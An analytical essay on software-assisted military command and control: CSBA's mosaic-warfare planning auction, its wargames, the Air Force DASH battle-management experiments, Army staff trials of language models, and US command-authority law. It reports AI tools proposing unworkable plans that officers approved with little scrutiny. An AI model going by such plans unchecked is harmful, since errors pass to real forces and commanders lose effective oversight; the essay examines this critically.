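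NATO's SAS-143 group had a subgroup on "Non-Human Intelligent Collaborators" and allowed for a mix of humans and such collaborators in its model. According to C2COE's *Agile Multi-Domain C2 of Socio-Technical Organizations in Complex Endeavors*, the group studied more broadly how to harmonise C2 among military and other organisations. The word "collaborator" suggests a participant working alongside the others, a somewhat different role from that of a program that recommends where the other participants should go.

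The cube would still have no axis for responsibility even if researchers agreed on how to count machines. A captain and a program with the same decision rights, contacts and information would occupy the same point, although only the captain could be held responsible for a decision.

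## How human command and machine control would work, step by step

Clark and colleagues designed their planning software for a force with many more parts than today's. They suggest replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several unmanned boats, and a pair of strike fighters with one fighter directing a group of drones and missiles. Each part would do only one or two jobs, so most tasks would need several parts. The main argument for having a machine do the planning is that a staff that can plan by hand for three destroyers might not keep up with thirty small craft.

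### Puzzle pieces and tiles

Tom Burns, who ran the DARPA office behind mosaic warfare, told Magnuson that today's weapons are like jigsaw pieces, each engineered to fit one place in one picture. Mosaic tiles, by contrast, can go almost anywhere. The main obstacle to combining weapons this freely is communication. In 2018 the F-22 and the F-35A, the US Air Force's two most advanced fighters, reportedly could not share data without giving away their position. The usual remedy is a common standard, but Dan Patt argued in DARPA's 2017 announcement that standards take years to agree on and then exclude later inventions. DARPA wanted tools that would connect two systems when a commander needed it.

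A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it. A destroyer carries a complete chain, with its own radar, officers and missiles, so an enemy who disables the ship breaks the chain. Suppose instead that five sensors, four command posts and six weapons are on separate craft and can all exchange data. They form a kill web, from which a commander can assemble 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 chains. If the enemy destroys one sensor, the commander can still assemble 96.

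Clark and colleagues value this variety largely for its effect on the enemy. They expect cheap satellites and drones to make hiding almost impossible, so they would attack the enemy's orientation, Boyd's term for how a combatant makes sense of what it observes. The enemy would see the American units but could not tell what they were about to do together.

The same variety makes planning harder for the American side. There are eight ways to divide three destroyers between two tasks. With twelve small units, four tasks, and the option of holding any unit back, there are 5¹² ways, or about 244 million. An experienced staff would discard most of these immediately, because doctrine and habit rule them out. People could hardly plan without that shortcut, but Clark and colleagues count it as a weakness, because an enemy who has studied American doctrine can discard the same options.

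In an April 2019 article, Clark, Patt and Schramm had already argued that staffs take too long to build force packages (the groups of units assembled for each task) by hand from so many pieces. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) provide some evidence for this in *Mosaic Warfare: Small and Scalable are Beautiful*, reporting that in wargames of urban combat, extra unmanned systems and managing radio emissions tended to overwhelm small command teams. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so he is not an independent source, but the finding is awkward for an advocate to report.

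The small units would replace only part of the force. They cannot travel far or house a headquarters, so Clark and colleagues would keep large crewed ships and aircraft to carry and supply them. In their wargames, they equipped the mosaic side by moving a tenth of projected procurement money into small units and spending about $100 billion of it.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the colonel who needs the bridge by morning has drones, jammers, mortars and a few ground robots as well as infantry and engineers. She first decides on an overall approach herself, without the software, based on her superiors' intent. She will stage a feint at the ford and take the bridge before dawn.

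She then types in task orders. In the version that CSBA built for its wargames, a task order specified the task, its context, location, timing and priority, and the acceptable risk. For example, she might order the guards cleared off the bridge by 4.30 as the top priority, accepting heavy drone losses but keeping soldier losses as low as possible. She also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software uses that estimate in every plan it produces, so if she selects twenty guards and there are sixty, all the plans will share that error.

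The software, which Clark and colleagues call the machine-enabled control system, next lists the forces she can communicate with, keeping the list short enough for one person to manage. She chooses which to make available, and might hold back a platoon as a reserve. This takes time, and meanwhile units may drift out of position, lose contact or come under fire. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the delay but expect it to be much shorter than ordinary staff planning.

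The system then asks the available units for bids. Each bid gives the unit's distance, speed, condition, capabilities and likelihood of success. Units can also propose tactics. Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-hailing app, which picks a driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soon. The comparison explains the matching well enough, but it doesn't account for an enemy trying to stop the units.

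The system uses the bids to assemble one or more candidate plans, or courses of action (COAs), and tests them by simulation. A detailed physical model may take minutes to run when the colonel has only seconds, so Clark and colleagues suggest adding machine learning, which would predict a plan's chances of success by comparing it with past operations. Neural networks need a lot of closely matching data for this. There may be little such data for jamming an enemy's air-defence radar, some of it from imitation radars, so the designers would instead use statistical methods that need less.

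This part of the design seems weakest at judging unusual plans, which are what its authors most hope to get from it. They want the software to find combinations that no staff would think of, and they argue that such a plan may work better than its estimated chance of success suggests, because the enemy won't expect it. But a model that learns from past operations has the least evidence for judging a plan unlike any of them. If the software gives an odd plan a 50% chance of success and a conventional one 60%, the colonel has to decide for herself how much surprise would improve the odd plan's chances.

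She and her staff check the plans against her strategy and her superiors' guidance. The time this takes limits how many tasks she can run at once. If she dislikes all the plans, she changes the task orders and runs the system again, though Clark and colleagues admit that each new run uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. In the wargames, players could not write their own plans, because CSBA wanted to stop them from slipping back into familiar tactics.

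Once the commander approves a plan, her staff issue the orders, though the system might later do this itself. Units that lose contact stay out of one another's way by using their own sensors and predicting what the others are doing. Units report when they finish, when they cannot go on, or when something happens that she asked to hear about, such as the arrival of enemy tanks.

### What the auction decides

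In CSBA's wargames, the system filled tasks in order of priority. This can settle a question the commander never answered, even though the system seems to be simply obeying her.

In this example, the colonel has ranked task A, driving the guards off the bridge, above task B, blocking the road that enemy reinforcements would use. Two units bid, and the table gives each unit's chance of success.

| | A: clear the bridge | B: block the road |
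|---|---|---|
| Unit X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit Y | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A system that fills A (clearing the bridge) first gives it to X, the higher bidder. That leaves Y with B (blocking the road), which it will probably fail. Swapping the two units would lower the chance of clearing the bridge from 0.9 to 0.8 but raise the chance of blocking the road from 0.3 to 0.8.

Let *a* be the value of succeeding at A and *b* the value of succeeding at B. The expected value of filling A first is 0.9*a* + 0.3*b*, and that of the swap is 0.8*a* + 0.8*b*. Filling A first is better only if 0.1*a* is greater than 0.5*b*, so A must be worth more than five times as much as B. If the bridge is worth three times as much as the road, the swap is better, with an expected value of 3.2*b* compared with 3.0*b*. If the bridge is worth six times as much, filling A first is better, with 5.7*b* compared with 5.6*b*.

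The colonel said only that A mattered more, not how much more. The system's rule of filling tasks in order gave the bridge over five times the weight of the road, so whoever wrote the rule made that judgement.

The case for the swap is stronger if she needs both tasks to succeed because reinforcements arriving by an open road might retake the bridge. If the results are independent, the chance of succeeding at both is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% when the system fills A first, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% after the swap. Adding up the tasks' separate values would leave this out, because the bridge is worth much less to her if the road is open.

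The programmers could have the system maximise total value, but then the colonel would have to supply the values as numbers, and few officers could say whether a bridge is worth three roads or six. It would probably be better to show her both plans with their chances of success and let her pick. CSBA's wargame system produced three courses of action each time, which would let her decide as long as one of them included the swap and they were not all versions of the same allocation.

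An error in a model's estimates can also decide what looks like a question of priorities. If X's real chance of blocking the road is 0.4 instead of the estimated 0.8, X belongs at the bridge whenever A is worth even slightly more than B.

Larger problems force the programmers to make more such choices. A computer can quickly find the best way to match single units to single tasks, even for thousands of them. The problem gets much harder when several units can combine on one task, as they would in mosaic warfare. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) discusses the similar problem of allocating missiles to targets when each missile has a known chance of destroying each target. Mathematicians have shown that this problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly in large cases. For a fixed number of targets, however,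 the paper gives a method that comes as close to the best answer as the user likes in reasonable time.

The claim by Clark and colleagues that their system could "exhaustively assess combinations" cannot be literally true of a large force. Forty units and ten tasks allow more than 10⁴¹ allocations if units can be held back. Real software would need shortcuts, such as filling tasks in order of priority, and the example shows how a shortcut can introduce a preference that the commander does not hold.

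### Fitting command to the radios

Armies usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a communications network to match. Clark and colleagues think this is partly why the Pentagon's networks have disappointed, since no network can keep every planned link open against an enemy who jams them. Context-centric C3 (command, control and communications) instead fits command to whatever links are open.

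A drone would need a link to only one other unit, which would relay its messages, and different parts of the network could use different kinds of radio. Software would manage the trade-off between how much data a link carries, how far it reaches and how long messages take. It would also exclude units from a commander's force if they were too hard to reach or if her tasks did not require them. She would not have to consider those units, but she might not know that one of them was nearly within range.

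When jamming breaks up the network, the system regroups the force into cells whose members can still reach one another. If the colonel loses contact with everyone on the far bank, the software might group an engineer section, four drones and a mortar team there under a lieutenant, who would have a copy of the planning software but hardly any staff. The cells share data whenever a link reopens. While the links are down, each cell uses its own sensors and models to predict what the others are doing.

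Clark and colleagues add that related tasks should stay under one commander, because two commanders who cannot communicate may set conflicting priorities. This rule can conflict with the division into cells. Clearing the guards and removing the explosives are related, but the best infantry may be in the colonel's cell and the engineers in the lieutenant's. The software could give the lieutenant both tasks and whatever weaker infantry she can reach. A force of interchangeable parts makes this possible, but using weaker infantry lowers the chance of success at the bridge. The software would be deciding to take that risk while the colonel could not object.

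The arrangement also depends on accurate predictions. If the lieutenant's software predicts that the colonel's mortars will stop firing at 4.30, and they don't, her engineers may walk into their fire. The no-fire line in an ordinary plan protects them better against that mistake, because everyone agreed on it before losing contact.

### Where the machine is supposed to stop

Clark and colleagues limit their design to narrow AI, which does a particular job. In this case, the job is to predict how well a plan would carry out the commander's task orders. Their example of general AI, which would go beyond the design, is a control system that determines "what tasks should be done", writes its own task orders and then approves the plan for carrying them out.

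They present this more as a difference in technology than as a prohibition. In 2020 that difference was a partial safeguard, because no available software could plausibly have set a commander's objectives. General-purpose models can now draft objectives, orders and plans, so the limit holds only if people enforce it.

The stated limit also lets the software choose units, tactics and routes after the colonel sets the tasks and before she approves the result. Clark and colleagues expect the software's role to grow from advising commanders to managing the execution of tasks. They expect commanders to examine each recommendation closely at first, then accept recommendations more readily as the system builds up a good record. A colonel who approved every plan without reading it would still be within the limit, because she would formally take the final step.

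Some loosening of this kind is reasonable. Officers check a new staff captain's work more carefully than the work of one they have trusted for years. John Waterston, a DARPA programme manager and naval reservist, told Magnuson that commanders would not use such systems without tests and demonstrations, because "they have to trust them". But success in familiar conditions is weak evidence of success in unfamiliar ones, and the software is supposed to produce unfamiliar plans. In CSBA's wargames, players soon accepted most of what a much simplified system proposed.

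Explanations could help the colonel judge when to examine a plan more closely. Clark and colleagues call them essential, because people cannot easily trace a machine-learning prediction back to the data behind it. They suggest a diagram of the plan showing the movements, the parts of the kill chain and the communications it needs. She might notice from the diagram that the plan sends trucks over a collapsed road, but it would not show her why the model predicts that the plan will work.

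*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility for civilian harm, argues that if software makes decisions faster than people can follow, commanders will lose track of the situation and lack the knowledge they need to be morally responsible for what happens. The paper recommends extensive simulation and exercises before a war, so that commanders learn the range of things the system might do. That seems sensible, and it would also give them a better reason to trust the system than having approved a series of its plans. The objection is weaker against CSBA's original design, where nothing happens until the commander approves a plan, than against the version where commanders have come to approve plans out of habit.

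### How the authors restated the idea

The proposal changed somewhat between 2019 and 2020. In the April 2019 article, command "must remain centralized with human leaders" while control was decentralised, partly into the operating systems of individual drones and weapons. The article said a DARPA programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Chains, was already working on the necessary software. By 2020, command was also dispersed, among the junior leaders of the cells. The 2019 phrase may have meant only that humans should keep command, but if read literally, it would give junior leaders less authority than the 2020 version.

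Clark and Patt later moved to the Hudson Institute, another American research organisation, and put more weight on what they called optionality, or how many good choices a commander has compared with the enemy. In a January 2021 commentary, *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, Clark criticised the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. He wanted tools that would show how a course of action affects the choices available afterwards. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, at a symposium that December, he described software that would help a commander plan a whole series of operations. The commander might open with many feints and probes to confuse and learn about the enemy, then make a few concentrated attacks.

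This gives the software a second goal that can conflict with the first. The plan most likely to take the bridge tonight may use up all the drones, and the colonel may want some tomorrow. Somebody has to decide how much to reduce the chance of taking the bridge in order to keep more options for tomorrow. A program that weighs the two goals needs that tradeoff as a number, just as the auction needed numbers for the bridge and the road.

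The later texts also rely less on exhaustive search. Clark and Patt, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, think software probably could not build every plan from scratch in time. It could instead adapt the closest plan from "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations, much as experienced officers do. This is more practical, but it may lose some of the originality that was the reason to use a machine, and in his symposium paper Clark still wanted plans from outside past engagements and doctrine. Walton's *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration* is a set of slides based partly on the CSBA study. On one slide Walton calls for a C2 scheme that assesses the "entire option space", and on another recommends reasoning by analogy. Software could perhaps combine the two approaches by changing an old plan until an enemy would no longer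 recognise it, though each change makes the old plan's success weaker evidence that the new one will work.

Clark and Patt also describe networks that organise themselves around whichever commanders can reach the most units needed for the force's missions. A captain with a good radio link could then direct more of the battle than a colonel with a poor one.

The name also varied. Hudson Institute's *Implementing Mosaic Warfare and Decision-Centric Operations* (2021), the announcement of an event with the head of Burns's old office at DARPA, uses the term "machine-assisted control". The diagrams in the 2020 study had already used that term, and four months after the event Clark was writing "machine control" again. The authors seem to have treated the two terms as interchangeable, although helping an officer control a force is a smaller role for a machine than controlling the force.

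## What wargames and experiments have shown

CSBA tried out human command and machine control in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against forces backed by rival great powers. In the second, it faced a regional power that was attacking American allies, and also had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. In the third and hardest game, part of a larger war around the Indian Ocean, the Americans had to weaken a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, with enemy ships and submarines offshore.

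Two American teams worked on each scenario. The traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce, planned by hand, and organised itself as it liked. CSBA split the mosaic team into a command cell and three planning cells. The command cell set the strategy, divided the missions or the territory among the planning cells, and assigned the large crewed ships and aircraft. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and used a simplified stand-in for the planning software. Clark and colleagues rated the two forces as about equal in overall capability.

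The enemy's moves followed a script, which the staff running the game could change in response to what the Americans did. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting and covered everything a team wanted to do at once. The staff worked out the results with a deterministic model, in which the same moves always have the same outcome, so they could replay a turn later with different units.

The games assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, machine planning and autonomous vehicles. Enemy jamming could break links, but mosaic units could always understand one another's data. The stand-in software used very simple descriptions of the units and, unlike the proposed system, could not simulate its plans. The results are therefore evidence only of how useful the technology might be if it worked.

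### Faster planning and cheaper losses

The mosaic cells issued orders sooner than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Their players saw the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the traditional team had to assign every unit and work out the tactics itself. The mosaic team also carried out more actions at once.

In the third game, both teams wanted to attack all over the western Indian Ocean at the same time. The mosaic team began with many attacks at narrow odds and lost a lot of units, most of them small or unmanned. It then concentrated on the main missile sites before spreading out again to stop the enemy from recovering. It reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases. The traditional team began in much the same way, but lost expensive units it could not spare and resorted to one operation at a time.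 It was still trying to destroy missile launchers in the last phase. The mosaic team lost more platforms, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

The teams differed in both their forces and their way of planning, so the games cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would have required two more teams, one planning for a mosaic force by hand and one using software to plan for a traditional force. The mosaic team's losses were probably cheaper mainly because its units were cheaper. Its faster planning probably came more from the software than from the force. Clark and colleagues accept that a tool for predicting how well a group of units would perform might have sped up the traditional team too.

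The mosaic team also had more people, because CSBA wanted as many participants as possible to try the new process. This could have favored the mosaic team, since a larger team can plan more tasks at once. But the smaller traditional team may also have had an advantage, because fewer people needed to agree.

In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions without any new software. Some of its players had played in earlier games, and this time they assumed that crewed units would work out their own tactics under mission command, which left the team free to plan the overall operation. As losses mounted, tactics needed more thought, and planning slowed again. The fifth turn took so long that the team had no time to plan a sixth.

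Delegating to subordinates therefore brought some of the benefit that CSBA hoped to get from software. This was van Creveld's second remedy, rearranging the work so that headquarters needs to know less. But delegation was easy in the game because the players could assume that their subordinates were competent, whereas a real commander has to train them first.

### Counting kill chains

CSBA measured the complexity of each force package as the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains its units could form. Suppose a package has 3 sensors, 2 command nodes and 4 weapons, and any of them can work together. It can form 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 chains, so its score is ln 24, or about 3.2. Doubling the weapons to 8 gives 48 chains and a score of about 3.9. The logarithm keeps large numbers manageable, so a package with 100,000 possible chains would score only 11.5.

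In the third game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic packages scored higher than three-quarters of the traditional ones. This result follows almost directly from how CSBA designed the force, because a package with more separate parts can nearly always form more chains. The score also counts chains that no sensible commander would use and that an enemy could ignore.

In theory, complexity confuses the enemy and slows its decisions, but the games used a scripted enemy, which could not be confused. The game staff did switch to alternative enemy plans after some of the mosaic team's moves, though not necessarily because of complexity. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the games left this question open and recommend live opponents in future. They also claim that simultaneous attacks would overwhelm an enemy's decision-making. The games showed that the mosaic team could launch more of these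 attacks, but not how they would affect an enemy commander.

### How players used the software

CSBA also wanted to know whether commanders could come to trust plans made by software. Players quickly accepted the system and most of its proposals, including some with unusual combinations of units. However, the rules did not let them write their own plans, and each new run of the software took time, so approving an adequate plan was often the easiest option.

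The software also gave each plan a figure of merit, a single number that combined the force's expected effectiveness with how well the plan met the task orders. Clark and colleagues say that it was not a true measure of capability, yet the teams focused on it when choosing. Suppose our colonel sees three plans for the bridge, with scores of 71, 68 and 52. If she always takes the highest, the formula determines her choice, and anyone who sees the scores could predict it without knowing anything about her.

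Players could partly test the software by changing their estimate of the enemy, reordering the tasks, asking for more reconnaissance or stating a preference for crewed or unmanned units, and then seeing how the plans changed. This taught them something about how the system worked. They also asked sensible questions about which communications a plan depended on, how the units would move, and why an odd-looking package needed a particular unit. The stand-in software could not answer these in detail.

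Clark and colleagues report that players often questioned the usefulness of unconventional plans but tended to accept proposals "without significant question or analysis". Both could be true if players noticed that a plan was odd but had no way to investigate it. If so, the games are good evidence that people will work with such software but weak evidence that they can judge its plans.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

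In 2025 the US Air Force began testing working software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force divides command and control into more than 50 decisions, and each of the first three experiments covered one. Software companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

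| | What the software had to do | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against a target or other object | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Pick the best available weapon for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's |
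| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, against 48% for people |

The service's account of the first experiment, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), describes how battle managers worked through one scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. The crews had more practice by the second scenario, which may explain part of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the software would have controlled for this.

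In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a battle manager who tried to look at all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked the options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). People chose from the ranked list, so the ranking largely determined which options they seriously considered.

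Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the per-plan figure. Claude's figures leave out the time a commander needs to check the plans, which is longer for ten plans than for three.

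The plans needed checking because some would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described one kind of mistake, which was proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such a plan can look reasonable to someone who does not know the weapon well. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule and expected later versions to make fewer.

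The third experiment gave the most striking result. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations, or invented facts, in the software's output. However, the comparison sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that participants trained mainly in air operations had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had to remember about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them.

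An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably do much better than 48%. But a real war could easily involve forces that people had never trained with, and software that stores every weapon's range would then help considerably. Ohlund also pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

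In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. A battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now complete five or six. The week's practice may have helped here too. Linking programs also lets errors build up. If each of three programs were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time.

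Ohlund compared the software's role to that of a staff officer who prepares options for a general. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes him as wanting computers to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he said that a human in the loop helps to build the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". CSBA's players fell between the two, since they wrote the task orders but did not help build the plans.

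A DASH experiment in July 2026 again compared crews with and without the tools, in scenarios where even the rules of engagement could change. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools could free some of the operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Later experiments would come closer to testing command if they posed the ambiguous problems Ohlund wants, in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect.

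### Staffs with language models

Army schools have used language models for the broader planning that a staff does for a general. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team could consult Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Early in the game, the team asked Donovan for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

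In an exercise earlier that month, army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they were not just copying it. But none of them brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an obvious omission, and neither did the software. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One missed topic is weak evidence for that, especially as the students missed it too, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

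The first of these games is more troubling for CSBA's proposal, because the players saw a finished plan before they had thought about the problem, and the plan shaped their later thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs work on a problem themselves before consulting the software. CSBA's procedure partly follows this advice, since the commander first decides on an overall approach and writes the tasks. But she doesn't sketch a plan of her own to compare with the software's proposals.

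In a one-day wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, AI software worked out how the enemy would react, and groups of students reviewed and validated the results (Hauck, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, 2026). An enemy simulated this way could respond to a mosaic force in ways that CSBA's script could not, though the result would depend on how realistic the reactions were. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another experiment at the college, in which two students with AI agents did the same analysis as a staff of 14. Such a comparison can show how much staff work software can replace, but it does not measure the quality of the commander's decisions.

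### Whether the human's choice made a difference

None of these tests measured whether the human's choice changed the outcome. CSBA compared two whole ways of fighting, and the Air Force compared people working without software to software alone or to people using it. To find out what the person contributes, researchers would also need to carry out the software's first choice without human approval and compare the results.

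People may contribute by catching bad plans. In the second DASH experiment, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. A battle manager who approved 100 of them unread would let through 30 bad ones. If she caught half of the bad ones and rejected no good ones, she would approve 85, of which 15, or about 18%, would be bad. If the tool were right 97% of the time, approving everything would let through only three bad plans in 100. An inattentive person with the better tool would therefore approve fewer bad plans than a fairly careful person with the worse one.

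These calculations depend on how many bad plans people catch, and the published DASH results do not include that figure. Researchers could measure it by planting errors, such as an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, and counting how many the battle managers catch. Planting errors will become more necessary as the tools improve, because a crew may go through dozens of plans without encountering a real error.

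People may also choose better among plans that would all work. CSBA could have tested this, because its deterministic model allowed the staff to replay any turn. They could have replaced the player's plan with the one that had the highest merit score, or with one picked at random, and checked whether the result was worse. Clark and colleagues mention that such replays were possible but report none.

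The commander may contribute most when she decides what the tasks should be. In the third CSBA game, the mosaic team spread its attacks, concentrated them and spread them again, and the software did not make those decisions. To measure the effect of such decisions, CSBA could have given several commanders the same force and software and compared the results of their campaigns.

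## Legal command authority when software assigns the forces

CSBA gave each planning cell in its wargames a third of the small units, which settled who could command those units. In a real operation, the best unit for a task may belong to another commander or another service. Software can find that unit in seconds, but the commander who wants it needs lawful authority over it or the cooperation of someone who has that authority.

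American commanders get their authority from statute and from their superiors' orders, which use standard grades of authority defined in joint doctrine. The fullest public account of these grades is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2013, amended 2017), known as Joint Publication 1. Two volumes have since replaced it, one on joint warfighting and one on the joint force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page dates the first to 27 August 2023. A commercial handbook, The Lightning Press' *The Joint Forces Operations & Doctrine SMARTbook*, dates the second to June 2020. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart listed both as current in March 2025, but readers need a military access card to open them. The grades seem to have survived, since the U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) still uses them.

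### Four kinds of authority

A combatant command runs American military operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport, with forces from several services. Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Commanders of combatant commands*, lists its commander's powers. They include directing operations, joint training and logistics; prescribing the chain of command; organising and employing forces; suspending subordinates; and convening courts-martial. The doctrinal term for this authority is COCOM, which people also use for the command itself.

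| | Who may hold it | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | Combatant commanders, who cannot delegate it | Full direction of assigned forces, including their logistics | Signing contracts for the government |
| OPCON (operational control) | Commanders at or below a combatant command | Organising forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives | Logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training |
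| TACON (tactical control) | Commanders at or below a combatant command | Directing movements and manoeuvres for a mission or task | Organising forces, supplying them, or changing a subordinate commander's function |
| Support | A commander whom a common superior names as the one to be helped | Setting the targets, timing and duration of the help | Choosing the forces and tactics |

COCOM contains OPCON, which contains TACON, and a combatant commander can delegate the two narrower grades. If our colonel has OPCON of an engineer company, she may place it under one of her battalions for a week. With only TACON, she may send it to the bridge at 4.30, but she may not turn it into a road-building unit. If the company is only supporting her, she may ask for the explosives to be gone by 4.30, and the company's own commander decides which platoon to send and how to do the job.

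Only combatant command (COCOM) rests directly on a statute. Operational control (OPCON) and tactical control (TACON) come from doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs have described since 2019 as official advice that leaves the commander's judgement paramount. A commander still cannot take another officer's unit on her own judgement, because she has only the authority that a law, directive or superior has given her. Orders normally use the doctrinal terms to specify the extent of that authority.

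### Control as something a person holds

In the terms operational control (OPCON) and tactical control (TACON), "control" means delegated command authority. The U.S. Air Force states in its 2025 doctrine that control "relates to authority, rather than the activity of directing forces". Airmen commonly use "control" for what a radar aircraft does when it directs fighters towards an enemy, but the Air Force wants them to call this battle management.

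In this vocabulary, most of what CSBA calls machine control would be machine battle management. In the legal sense, "machine control" would mean that the software holds authority over troops, which the current rules do not provide for. Under Section 164, the president assigns "an officer" to lead a combatant command. Doctrine gives OPCON and TACON to commanders, who remain responsible for a mission even after delegating the authority to carry it out.

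The software fits more easily into the role of a staff. A staff works out plans and issues orders in the commander's name, using authority she has delegated. A staff officer at a higher headquarters has no independent authority over the staffs below. Friedman and Garard (2020), both Marine officers, go further in *Clarifying Command* and treat computers purely as means. They regard command and control as a human activity that communications and data processing make possible.

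The U.S. Air Force also has a role between staff and commander. A mission commander leads a large group of aircraft on one mission and makes decisions on behalf of the air component commander, who runs the whole air campaign. According to the Air Force, the mission commander holds delegated decision authority but neither command nor control. The Air Force can therefore delegate particular decisions without transferring OPCON or TACON. Someone could propose a similar arrangement for software, although the Air Force gives the role to a named individual who can answer for those decisions.

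### A marketplace for military units

DARPA has built software to help mission commanders find sensors, weapons and supporting units in any service and give them new tasks during an operation. DARPA's *ACK* page describes the programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, which adapts methods from online commerce. Commanders who need these assets are the consumers, and those who have them are the suppliers. A "virtual liaison" represents each supplier in a marketplace that matches requests with offers.

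Suppliers offer an effect, such as jamming a particular radar, without having to reveal how they would produce it, which protects secret equipment. Tim Grayson, then head of the DARPA office responsible, described the idea at a conference in June 2020. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, an available unit "raises its hand", and an aircraft might offer to help with an Army problem without the Army needing to know how. DARPA had given BAE Systems a software contract worth about $3.1 million in December 2019.

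DARPA tried the software in an Air Force demonstration between 31 August and 4 September 2020. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), an air commander faced incoming cruise missiles. The software analysed thousands of options, then recommended which units to use and how to coordinate them. After the commander selected one, the software passed it to other programs, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

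The demonstration showed that software could turn one human choice into action by several systems, but it is much weaker evidence about authority. DARPA's announcement does not cover whether the commander already had control of the recommended units, whether any supplier could have refused, or how long the selection took. DARPA lists each domain's separate authorities and missions among the programme's main obstacles, because they make it hard to compare the value of a new task with that of a unit's current work.

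### An Army task and a Navy drone

Suppose the colonel belongs to a joint task force. She enters a task order for someone to watch the road that enemy reinforcements would use, from 3:00 to 5:00. The winning bid comes from a Navy drone twelve minutes away, which is looking for hostile small boats near a destroyer. A Navy commander has OPCON of the drone, and the joint task force commander is the common superior of both officers.

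The software's match does not give the colonel any authority over the drone. She can lawfully get the drone's help in at least three ways.

| | Pool delegated in advance | Support relationship | Consent for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The joint commander sets the rules, and the colonel approves the match | The colonel sets the target and timing, and the Navy commander picks the drone | The Navy commander |
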